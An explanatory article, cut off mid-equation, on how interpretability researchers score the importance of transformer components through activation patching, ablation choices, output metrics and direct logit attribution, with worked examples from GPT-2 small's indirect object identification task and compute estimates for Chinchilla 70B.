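# Choosing which parts of a large language model to inspect: importance scores as a filter before interpretation

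## The parts of a language model, and why they cannot all be inspected

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most current models are transformers, which stack dozens of layers, each with many units that compute in parallel. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithms a trained network carries out, and much of their work is finding out what individual units do. A large model has thousands of larger units and millions of smaller ones, and most seem to matter little for any one prediction. Researchers therefore often start by giving every unit an importance score, which measures how much it affects or contributes to a chosen output, and then closely study only the units with high scores.

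A component is any part of the model that a researcher can score and inspect on its own, from a whole layer down to a single neuron.

### A running example

Given the opening "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", any competent model predicts "Mary" as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues called this task indirect object identification and studied it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. One simple way to solve it is to list the names so far, cross out any name that occurs twice, and answer with the one that remains.

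The task also has a convenient output metric, the single number whose change a researcher tracks. A model gives every possible next word a raw score, the logit, before it produces probabilities. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is the logit difference, and a difference of *d* makes the right name *e*<sup>*d*</sup> times as probable as the wrong one. Over more than 100,000 template sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The average probability of that name was only 49%, presumably because many other words could follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference ignores those words.

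Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because the templates vary in controlled ways.

### From tokens to logits

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later component adds its output. The formulas below follow *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), where $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$. They omit the rescaling that modern models apply to the stream before each component uses it.

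Each layer contains a set of attention heads and one MLP layer (also known as a feed-forward layer). An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query $x_i W_Q$ for the current position, and a key $x_j W_K$ and a value $x_j W_V$ for the current position and every earlier one. Each head has its own matrices $W$, fixed in training. The match between query and key sets the attention weight:

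$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then adds to the stream at position $i$ the vector

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O .$$

Queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it passes on. For the Mary and John sentence, Wang and colleagues found three heads in the later layers of GPT-2 small that copy "Mary" into the output, which they called name movers. At the final position, these heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average. Other heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and another group uses this signal to reduce the name movers' attention to "John".

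An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and passes every resulting number through a nonlinear function $g$. Each of these numbers is the activation $n_u$ of one neuron, and each neuron has its own fixed output vector $w_u$. The layer adds the weighted total to the stream:

$$m_i = \sum_u n_u w_u, \qquad n = g(x_i W_{\text{in}}).$$

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

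### Why a sum makes separate scores possible

Heads and MLP layers change the stream only by adding to it. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the components added, and the logits follow as

$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{s}\Big(x^{0} + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} h^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell} m^{\ell}\Big) W_U ,$$

where $\ell$ runs over layers and $s$ is a scale factor that keeps the vector at a standard size. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, wrote the equation in this form for Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. Multiplying out the bracket gives one term for each head and one for each MLP layer, so every component has its own share in the logit of "Mary".

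Program code tends to hide this structure. It usually joins the results of all heads in a layer end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that splitting this matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and adding the products gives an identical result. Because the outputs are added, a researcher can test what would happen if one head had produced something else by subtracting its old output from the stream and adding a new one, while leaving every other component's output as it was.

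The factor $s$ depends on the whole vector, so the terms are separate only when $s$ is fixed. Lieberum and colleagues found that changing a single component usually moved $s$ very little, but they warned that the approximation may fail if someone sets components in the last few layers to zero, since those layers supply most of the vector's size. A component's term also leaves out its effects through later components. For example, the heads that steer the name movers away from "John" matter because of what the name movers then do, and the heads' own terms may not show this effect.

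Some recent models depart from the plain running sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream that is several times wider than usual, with a matrix that remixes its contents at each layer. *Kimi K3* (2026), the report on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes "Attention Residuals", which let a layer draw on a weighted mixture of earlier outputs. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks, and the deepest layers draw on at most nine source vectors. If the mixing weights are held fixed, the output should still split into a sum, but each term has extra factors that change with the prompt. Most of the published evidence on importance scores comes from models that use the plain running sum.

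### Counting the candidates

OPT-66B, an open model from Meta, has 64 layers of 72 heads, or 4,608 heads in all, and 36,864 neurons in each MLP layer (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, 2022). Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads in all, and 80 MLP layers. Its residual stream is 8,192 numbers wide (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). The smaller Chinchilla models listed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) have four neurons per MLP layer for every number in the stream. If the 70B model has the same ratio, it has 32,768 neurons per MLP layer.

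Researchers often want to know whether a component matters and at which word. They then count nodes, where a node is one component at one token position. This multiplies every total by the number of tokens in the prompt.

| Unit in Chinchilla 70B | Components | Nodes on a 1,024-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | 80 | 81,920 |
| Attention head | 5,120 | about 5.2 million |
| MLP neuron | about 2.6 million | about 2.7 billion |

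Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, give the same figure of 2.7 billion neuron nodes. Testing one node exactly requires a separate run of the model. At one run per second, testing them all would take 85 years for a single prompt, and a reliable average needs many prompts. Bansal and colleagues faced the same problem at a much smaller scale. They could remove each of OPT-66B's 64 MLP layers in turn and measure the loss in accuracy, but they judged this infeasible for its 4,608 heads and estimated the heads' importance from gradients instead.

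Human time is even scarcer. A researcher who spent five minutes on each of Chinchilla's attention heads would need about 427 hours to go through them once. At the same rate, the neurons would take about 25 years without a break.

Coarse units keep the list of candidates short, but a whole MLP layer may do many unrelated things, and a high score for it gives little information about which of them mattered. Many recent models have units of intermediate size. These mixture-of-experts models divide the MLP layer into smaller networks, called experts, and a router activates only a few of them for each token. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 256 routed experts in each of 60 layers, or 15,360 candidates. Kimi K3 activates 16 of 896 experts per token, so the router excludes 98% of a layer's routed experts at each position before anyone computes a score. But each expert still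 contains many neurons. One in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768, going by the figures in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026).

Single neurons have a different drawback, which is that many respond to several unrelated concepts. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to networks representing more features than they have neurons. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector inside the model as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and therefore the number of candidates. The dictionaries used in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) held eight features for every number in the original vector. A dictionary never reproduces the model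 exactly, and the leftover error becomes one more candidate, which nobody can interpret.

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Earlier comparisons had scored the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output. When Arora and colleagues instead scored the neuron activations inside the layer, they needed about one-hundredth as many components to account for the same share of the model's behaviour. With a better scoring method, the neurons matched the learned features. They argue that this is because the function $g$ acts on each neuron separately, which encourages single neurons to carry meaning, while nothing in the architecture singles out the individual numbers of the output. Their main test covered only subject-verb agreement in templated sentences, but it shows that the choice of unit can change the apparent size of a mechanism a hundredfold in the same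 model.

### Score first, interpret second

Because of these numbers, researchers usually work in two stages. They first score every component with a method that takes little compute, then interpret the few with the highest scores. For interpretation, they rely mainly on attention patterns, which show the positions a head draws on; promoted words, found by multiplying a component's output by $W_U$ to see which tokens it makes more or less likely; and activating examples, the texts on which a neuron responds most strongly.

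Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) built the procedure into software, the *LM Transparency Tool*. It uses scores from a single run of the model to draw the important part of the computation behind one prediction, and lets the user click through to individual heads and neurons. In one example, a small model completes a sentence about a war that began in 1732, and the display shows an MLP layer promoting numbers above 32, which are consistent with an end year later than the start year.

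They score first partly to save labour, but also because many heads and neurons do their job only in specific cases and are "dormant" otherwise, so inspecting them makes sense only on inputs where they are active. A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so even a head that contributes nothing to a prediction produces a complete attention pattern, and a researcher can easily read meaning into it. The tool therefore also displays a contribution map, whose entries sum to the head's importance and fade when the head is dormant. Attention patterns are also becoming less widely available. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers carry a fixed-size running state instead of a separate weight for every earlier token.

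*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of grammar in the small open model pythia-1b, is a current example of this procedure. It describes a gradient-based ranking of MLP neurons followed by causal tests of the candidates. All 18 neurons in the final set came from the top 35 of the ranking. This is evidence that the ranking ordered the neurons well, but weaker evidence that the list was complete, because the ranking also determined which neurons were tested.

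### The assumption that few components matter

A filter of this kind is useful only if a small number of components drive a given prediction. Two 2019 studies of attention heads, both on models far smaller than today's, popularized this idea.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads one at a time from an English-French translation model. The model's encoder, which processes the source sentence, has 96 self-attention heads. Removing a single head changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount in only 8 cases, and in 4 of those the quality improved. When they ranked heads by a gradient-based score and removed many together, they could cut about 20% of the translation model's heads, and 40% of those in the language model BERT, without noticeable loss, but performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

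Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went further. They removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-Russian model and lost 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality on which strong systems of the time scored in the thirties. They had first scored the heads, then examined the high scorers and found that some attended to neighbouring words, some followed grammatical relations and one picked out rare words. Heads with these roles were the last to be removed. Much of the gap between 20% and nearly 80% is probably due to differences in method, because Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they removed heads, which let the remaining ones adapt, and they didn't remove any decoder heads.

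Neither study quite justifies using importance scores as a filter. Both measured average quality over a test set, and a head that is dispensable on average may be decisive for one sentence. Also, if two heads do the same work, removing either one alone does no harm, even though the model uses both. Michel and colleagues accordingly described most heads as redundant "given the rest of the model", and *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) likewise interprets the pruning results as a sign of redundancy. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in the MLP layers of GPT-2 small. Disabling any single layer after the first did little harm to performance on the Mary and John task, but disabling all of them after the first destroyed it.

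Later studies of particular behaviours provide better support. Wang and colleagues traced most of the Mary and John task to 26 heads, active at 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. Lieberum and colleagues found that 45 heads and MLP layers in Chinchilla supplied 80% of the positive direct contributions to the right answer on multiple-choice questions, while many others made small contributions. Arora and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the subject-verb agreement behaviour of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with only about 200 neurons.

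Researchers picked these tasks partly because they are tidy and have one-token answers. It is less clear how far the pattern extends to ordinary text. Tufanov and colleagues noticed that, even within a single passage, the important part of the computation was narrow for some predictions and fairly wide for others, so a sensible shortlist probably has to vary in length between predictions.

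## Measuring importance by changing a component

The most direct test of whether a component matters is to change its output while the model runs and see how far the prediction moves. Kramár and colleagues write the exact effect of a component $n$ on a prompt $x$ as

$$I(n; x) = \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid n \leftarrow v)\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(M(x)\big).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the logits on prompt $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the output metric computed from them, and $n \leftarrow v$ means overwriting the component's output with a replacement value $v$. Components before $n$ don't change. Those after it run again on the altered residual stream, so the effect includes any resulting changes in their outputs. Kramár and colleagues average the effect over many prompts and use the absolute value of that average as the importance score. A head that raises the logit difference on half the prompts and lowers it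 equally on the other half therefore scores zero.

The formula does not specify what $v$ should be, which run it should go into or which metric to use. Each of these choices can change the ranking.

### One measurement, step by step

In activation patching, $v$ is the component's own output on a second prompt, the contrast prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured the heads of GPT-2 small this way on the Mary and John task. For one head, the procedure has three runs:

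1. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and save the head's output.
2. Run it on a contrast prompt with the second "John" changed to "Mary". The right answer is now "John", so the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" should be negative.
3. Run the contrast prompt again, overwrite the head's output with the saved one, let the later layers recompute, and record the logit difference.

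Zhang and Nanda then rescale the result so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the patch fully restored the original answer:

$$\text{normalized effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{contrast}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{contrast}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the original ("clean") prompt, −3.5 on the contrast prompt and −2.1 in the patched run. The patch has recovered 1.4 of the 7 points between the two prompts, so the head scores 0.2. The researcher then repeats the patched run for every other head.

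The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. They should also differ only in the respect under study, because patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not a component that only makes the answer a country, since that component does the same thing on both.

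The choice of which word to change can determine whether the most important heads are detected. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect over 500 prompts was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. When they changed only the second "John", they missed most of the three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" into the output. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Their explanation is that the first change traces which name is the answer, while the second traces where the model handles the names themselves. They recommend trying several kinds of change.

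Good contrast prompts take work to write, and some tasks may not allow any. Pairs are easier to find for reward models, which score finished answers, because preference data already matches each preferred answer with a dispreferred one. The software library *reward-lens*, described in a 2026 paper of the same name, uses these pairs to study reward models. The two answers can differ in length, so the library patches only the positions that both have.

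### What to put in the component's place

Without a contrast prompt, a researcher can still ablate the component, which means replacing its output with an uninformative value. Researchers use several such values, which remove different information.

| Replacement value | What it removes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The whole output, including any part that is the same on every prompt | Zero may be far from anything the component normally produces |
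| Mean over many prompts | Whatever varies from prompt to prompt | The average may match no real output |
| Output on a random other prompt | Whatever is specific to this prompt | It brings in information about the other prompt |
| Output on a matched contrast prompt | Only what differs between the two prompts | It may leave useful information in place |
| Optimal constant | Whatever varies from prompt to prompt | It needs training, and may still carry weak information |

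The oldest way to ablate an attention head is to replace its output with zero, which is called zero ablation. According to Kadem and Zheng's survey, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel and colleagues introduced the method in their 2019 pruning study and measured the loss of accuracy. Its weakness is that zero is not necessarily a neutral value for a trained network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Later layers may depend on a constant that the component always adds, and zero ablation removes this constant along with the part of the output that varies with the input.

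How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much accuracy models lost on grammar tests under each method. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the two sets of losses were almost perfectly correlated (0.988 to 0.999). These models have average activations very near zero, so both methods replace an activation with nearly the same value. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often well away from zero. Much of the methodological research on ablation used GPT-2, so its warnings about zero ablation may be too strong for some newer models.

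Ablation and patching can also disagree when a component adds the same large vector on both prompts. Replacing one output with the other then has no effect, but removing the component may severely damage the model's performance. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, the patching effect depends on how much a component's activity differs between prompts, the ablation effect depends on its activity on a single prompt, and neither effect limits the size of the other.

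### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to separate two kinds of damage that a replacement value can do. The first, deletion, is the loss of the information the component was carrying, and it is the only kind an importance score should measure. The second, spoofing, is the insertion of false information, which may cause later layers to process the prompt as if it were a different one, or to combine signals that never occur together.

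Their remedy is to replace the output with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, D\big(M(x \mid n \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far the altered predictions lie from the original ones. A constant contains no information about the prompt, so deletion is complete. Any extra loss under zero, mean or random-prompt replacement must then come from spoofing, since those values contain no more information about the prompt than the constant does. There is no formula for $a^{*}$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

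The comparison of the methods covered the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small and used the Mary and John task. The contrast prompts replaced the names with different, randomly chosen ones.

| Replacement value | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of loss under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with contrast-prompt scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random other prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
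| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Contrast prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. Optimal ablation by definition gives the lowest loss of any method that uses no information about the prompt, so the finding is the size of the gap. For a filter, the last column matters more than the first, because the shortlist depends on the order of the scores. If zero ablation inflated every score ninefold, the shortlist would stay the same, but a correlation of 0.590 means that it also changes the order a good deal. The comparison has no ground truth. It shows that optimal ablation agrees best with contrast prompts, which have blind spots of their own.

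Li and Janson also applied the idea to factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. They erased the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored the outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at a time, at the last token. When they erased the subject with the older method of adding random noise to its tokens, the best window recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, and a group of middle layers that probably play little part still recovered 7.0% on average. With an optimal constant, the best window recovered 42.6% and the middle layers 1.7%. This clearer separation between high and low scorers makes it easier to draw up a shortlist. However, each component needs its own training run, whereas zero ablation needs no training.

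A better replacement value doesn't remove every problem with testing one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablated one head at a time to look for GPT-2 small's backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. Replacing each head's output with zeros gave a ranking score of 0.603, compared with 0.691 for outputs from random prompts and 0.753 for mean outputs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

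### States the model never normally enters

A patched head contributes an output that it does produce on some prompt, but the combination of that output with the rest of the residual stream may be new. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's normal states fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a point at the disc's right edge with the vertical coordinate of a point at its top gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, well outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that patching individual coordinates will eventually produce points outside the normal range for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. They also measured three common kinds of intervention in trained networks, and all three moved activations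 away from their natural range.

The shift often does no harm, because later layers don't respond to changes in that direction. It does harm when it activates a pathway the model never uses on real text, because the patch then yields the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often this happens by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The test prompts alone never activated these pathways, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions had relied on them. A patched state's distance from its nearest natural neighbour was a poor warning sign. On a pronoun task, patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than other successful patches did.

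In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their normal range, but in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task did. Those interventions came from an optimizer trained to change the answer without using the directions that normally carry the relevant information. Copying one output from a similar prompt involves no such search and seems much safer. The test can miss unnatural combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range.

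Random noise is riskier than a real contrast prompt. Zhang and Nanda found that the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name in clean prompts. After noise was added to the second "John", they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. A first-layer head that normally helps by detecting the repeated name appeared to hurt the answer. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers fully recovered the right name's logit when the contrast was a real sentence, but recovered only about half of it under noise. In factual recall, noise produced a peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times higher than real contrast prompts did. Zhang and Nanda recommend real prompts wherever the tokens can be matched, though they don't call the noise-based peak an illusion.

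### Damaging a good run or restoring a damaged one

The three-run example above used denoising, which copies a component's clean output into the contrast run to see whether this restores the right answer. Noising copies the contrast output into the clean run to see whether the answer gets worse. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it.

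Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds when both words are present. The contrast prompts are random words. Noising finds both components because the model needs both to produce the answer. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head brings back "Nobel" but "Peace" is still missing. If instead two heads could each supply the answer alone, denoising would find both and noising would find neither.

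A null result is therefore easy to misread. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, states that if restoring an activation leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. That conclusion would be wrong for the head in the Nobel example.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how far apart the two directions are in real models. Write $Y_{gg}$ for the metric on the good run and $Y_{bb}$ for the metric on the bad one. $Y_{gb}$ is the good run with one component's output taken from the bad run, and $Y_{bg}$ is the reverse. Then

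$$\underbrace{(Y_{gg} - Y_{gb})}_{\text{noising}} - \underbrace{(Y_{bg} - Y_{bb})}_{\text{denoising}} = Y_{gg} - Y_{gb} - Y_{bg} + Y_{bb}.$$

The right-hand side is an interaction term. It is zero if the component's contribution simply adds to everyone else's, and it grows when the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. They prove that its size is at most

$$\lVert \delta_{\text{component}} \rVert \cdot \lVert \delta_{\text{rest}} \rVert \cdot (\text{maximum curvature}),$$

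where each $\delta$ is the change in an output between the two prompts, and the curvature says how far the later layers depart from a straight-line response. Similar prompts should thus give similar rankings in both directions, and they did. For GPT-2 small's heads, the rank correlation between noising and denoising was 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word. On the Mary and John task it was 0.919 when the contrast swapped the names and 0.509 when it replaced them with three unrelated ones. In GPT-2 medium, the last figure fell to 0.15.

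Denoising and noising can rank the same head very differently. With unrelated names as the contrast, restoring head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, raised the logit difference by 2.575 points (denoising), more than any other head. Removing it from a good run (noising) lowered the difference by only 0.294 points, which ranked it twelfth, probably because other heads made up for much of the loss. Nine heads that track repeated names and their positions showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising, so a shortlist of the top 26 heads by denoising would have left out almost all of the mechanism that detects the second "John".

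Very similar prompts make the two rankings more alike, but both remain incomplete. With the swapped-name contrast, noising also missed four of these heads, including one it had ranked second with unrelated names.

Because heads can interact, one head's measured effect may not hold after another head changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time generally can't settle this, because it never produces the states in which both have changed. In a direct test on GPT-2 small, changing a head that steers the name movers altered the effect of replacing a name mover's output by only 2.62% of its usual size in the median run. A repeat on 24 new prompts gave a similar result, though Kadu and colleagues still call the finding exploratory.

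Vaidyanathan and colleagues report much larger changes for two heads that push toward the wrong name. Removing one of the steering heads roughly halved their effects. The two results are probably compatible, because Kadu and colleagues held the later head's output fixed, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues allowed it to be recomputed. The upstream change seems to leave the effect of a given output much the same, but it may change what the later head outputs.

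### Which number to watch

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several output metrics, since this takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, and relying most on the logit difference when they disagree. The logit difference is close to a linear function of the final residual stream, so a head that adds one point does so whatever the starting level. It is also unaffected by heads that raise the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally. Its main flaw is that, in denoising, a patch that merely disrupts the model may look like a partial repair, because the contrast run strongly favours "John" and the disruption may lower that logit. Checking the two logits separately shows when this has happened.

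The log probability of "Mary" is also a reasonable measure, but it levels off once "Mary" is the top guess, and it gives high scores to heads that make any name more likely. Probability distorts more, because the effect of changing a logit depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a logit can take a word from 50% to 88%, or from 0.2% to 1.5%. Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes, so when several components contribute, it can attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to tip the answer. It is therefore a poor measure of single components, although it is suitable for checking a finished explanation.

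Probability also can't fall below zero, which limits how much a patch can lower it. GPT-2 small has two heads that push toward the wrong name, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they used probability. In their contrast runs, "Mary" had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. A head needed an effect below about −0.027 to count as detected, and the missed head had an effect of −0.022. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" in the contrast run fell to 0.0005, and they missed both heads using probability.

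The choice of metric can also change where a mechanism appears to be. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name were 4.33 times as important as those at its middle tokens when importance was measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as important when it was measured by logit difference. A researcher who used only probability would conclude that the computation was concentrated at the last token, a conclusion the logit difference barely supports.

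Another option is KL divergence, which compares the full distribution over next words after the change with the original one. It detects harmful components as well as helpful ones, but it also picks up many changes unrelated to the task.

### Direct and total effect

Activation patching lets every later component respond to the change, so it measures a component's total effect. The simplest case has three nodes:

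```
A ─────────────────> output
│                      ^
└───────> B ───────────┘
```

Suppose component A's output reaches the model's output directly through the residual stream, and a later component, B, also takes A's output as input and adds its own output to the stream. If patching A adds 2 points to the logit difference along the direct path, and the resulting change in B's output subtracts 1.5, then A has a direct effect of 2, an indirect effect of −1.5, and a total effect of 0.5.

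To measure the direct effect exactly, the researcher patches A while holding B at the output $b$ that it had in the untouched run:

$$I_{\text{direct}}(A) = \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid A \leftarrow v,\; B \leftarrow b)\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(M(x)\big).$$

In a real model, the researcher has to hold every later component in this way. The indirect effect is whatever remains of the total.

The total effect measures how the answer would change if the component changed, but it can be small because two large effects cancel. The direct effect misses components that work through others. A component at any token before the last has no direct effect on the next word, because only a later attention head can carry its output to the final position. This is probably why the median ratio of direct to total effect was zero for the MLP neurons that Kramár and colleagues examined. Among the neurons with any direct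 effect, the median was 0.77.

Path patching is a more selective form of patching in which the change in A reaches only one chosen later component. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish two cases that ordinary patching can't separate, one where A affects the output only through B and one where A affects it directly and B amplifies or dampens the result.

### What exhaustive measurement costs

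Each exact measurement takes its own patched run, while two unpatched runs per prompt pair serve for all components. Testing each of Chinchilla 70B's 5,200 heads and MLP layers at a single token position on 128 prompt pairs takes

$$5{,}200 \times 128 = 665{,}600$$

patched runs. The number rises quickly with finer units and more positions. The neuron counts are again estimates.

| What the researcher patches in Chinchilla 70B | Nodes | Patched runs for 128 pairs | Time at one run per second |
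|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, one position | 5,200 | 665,600 | 7.7 days |
| Neurons, one position | 2.6 million | 336 million | 10.6 years |
| Heads and MLP layers, 1,024 positions | 5.3 million | 682 million | 21.6 years |
| Neurons, 1,024 positions | 2.7 billion | 344 billion | about 10,900 years |

Running many prompts in parallel saves time, and a patched run can reuse the saved results of all layers before the patch, which should halve the computation on average, roughly. Even with both, testing every neuron individually remains impractical. Measuring both directions doubles the number of runs, and testing the 5,200 larger components in pairs to look for interactions would take 1.7 billion runs even at a single position.

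Patching every component is practical on small models. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, and the Mary and John sentence has 14 tokens, so patching each component at each token over 128 pairs takes fewer than 280,000 short runs. On large models, researchers usually reserve exact patching for components they have already selected using a score that takes less compute.

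## Reading contributions from a single forward pass

The scores that take the least compute come from one ordinary run of the model. The researcher saves every component's output and calculates from these vectors how much each component contributed to the prediction. The researcher doesn't change any outputs during the run, so these scores need no replacement value and usually no contrast prompt.

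### Direct logit attribution

If the researcher holds the scale factor $s$ fixed, the logits are a sum with one term per component. Direct logit attribution reads off the term for one component and one word. Apart from the scale factor, Ferrando and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c, w) = \frac{1}{s}\, f_c \cdot u_w,$$

where $f_c$ is the component's output at the last token and $u_w$ is the column of the unembedding matrix $W_U$ for the word $w$. Subtracting the score for "John" from the score for "Mary" gives the component's contribution to the logit difference. Suppose a head's output, after scaling, is (2, 1), and the columns for "Mary" and "John" are (1, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.1). The head then adds 2.5 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.5 to the logit of "John", so it contributes 2 points to the difference.

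The formula also works for smaller pieces. For a neuron, its term $n_u w_u$ in the MLP layer's output takes the place of $f_c$. A head's score splits into one part for each token $j$ that the head attends to:

$$\frac{1}{s}\, a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O \cdot u_w,$$

where $i$ is the last position. For a name mover, this shows whether its contribution to the answer "Mary" really came from the earlier token "Mary". Each score is a single dot product, so even the 2.6 million neurons of Chinchilla 70B need no further runs. Lieberum and colleagues used direct effects to select their 45 heads and MLP layers in that model.

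*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that places digits in a grid, as in Sudoku. When a column already contains a digit, some heads lower that digit's logit in every cell of the column and slightly raise it in neighbouring columns. As a check, the study replaces the heads' outputs with their averages and measures how much the logits of illegal placements change.

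### Errors and blind spots of the direct score

Removing a component would also change the scale factor, which direct logit attribution ignores. If $r$ is the final residual stream, the exact direct effect of removing the component is

$$\frac{r \cdot u_w}{s(r)} - \frac{(r - f_c) \cdot u_w}{s(r - f_c)} .$$

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 text sequences. The average error was 49% of the average direct effect. In a version of the model they had retrained to work without this rescaling, the error was zero.

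This seems to conflict with the finding of Lieberum and colleagues that changing one component barely moves $s$. But the difference between the exact effect and the score is

$$(r - f_c)\cdot u_w \left(\frac{1}{s(r)} - \frac{1}{s(r - f_c)}\right),$$

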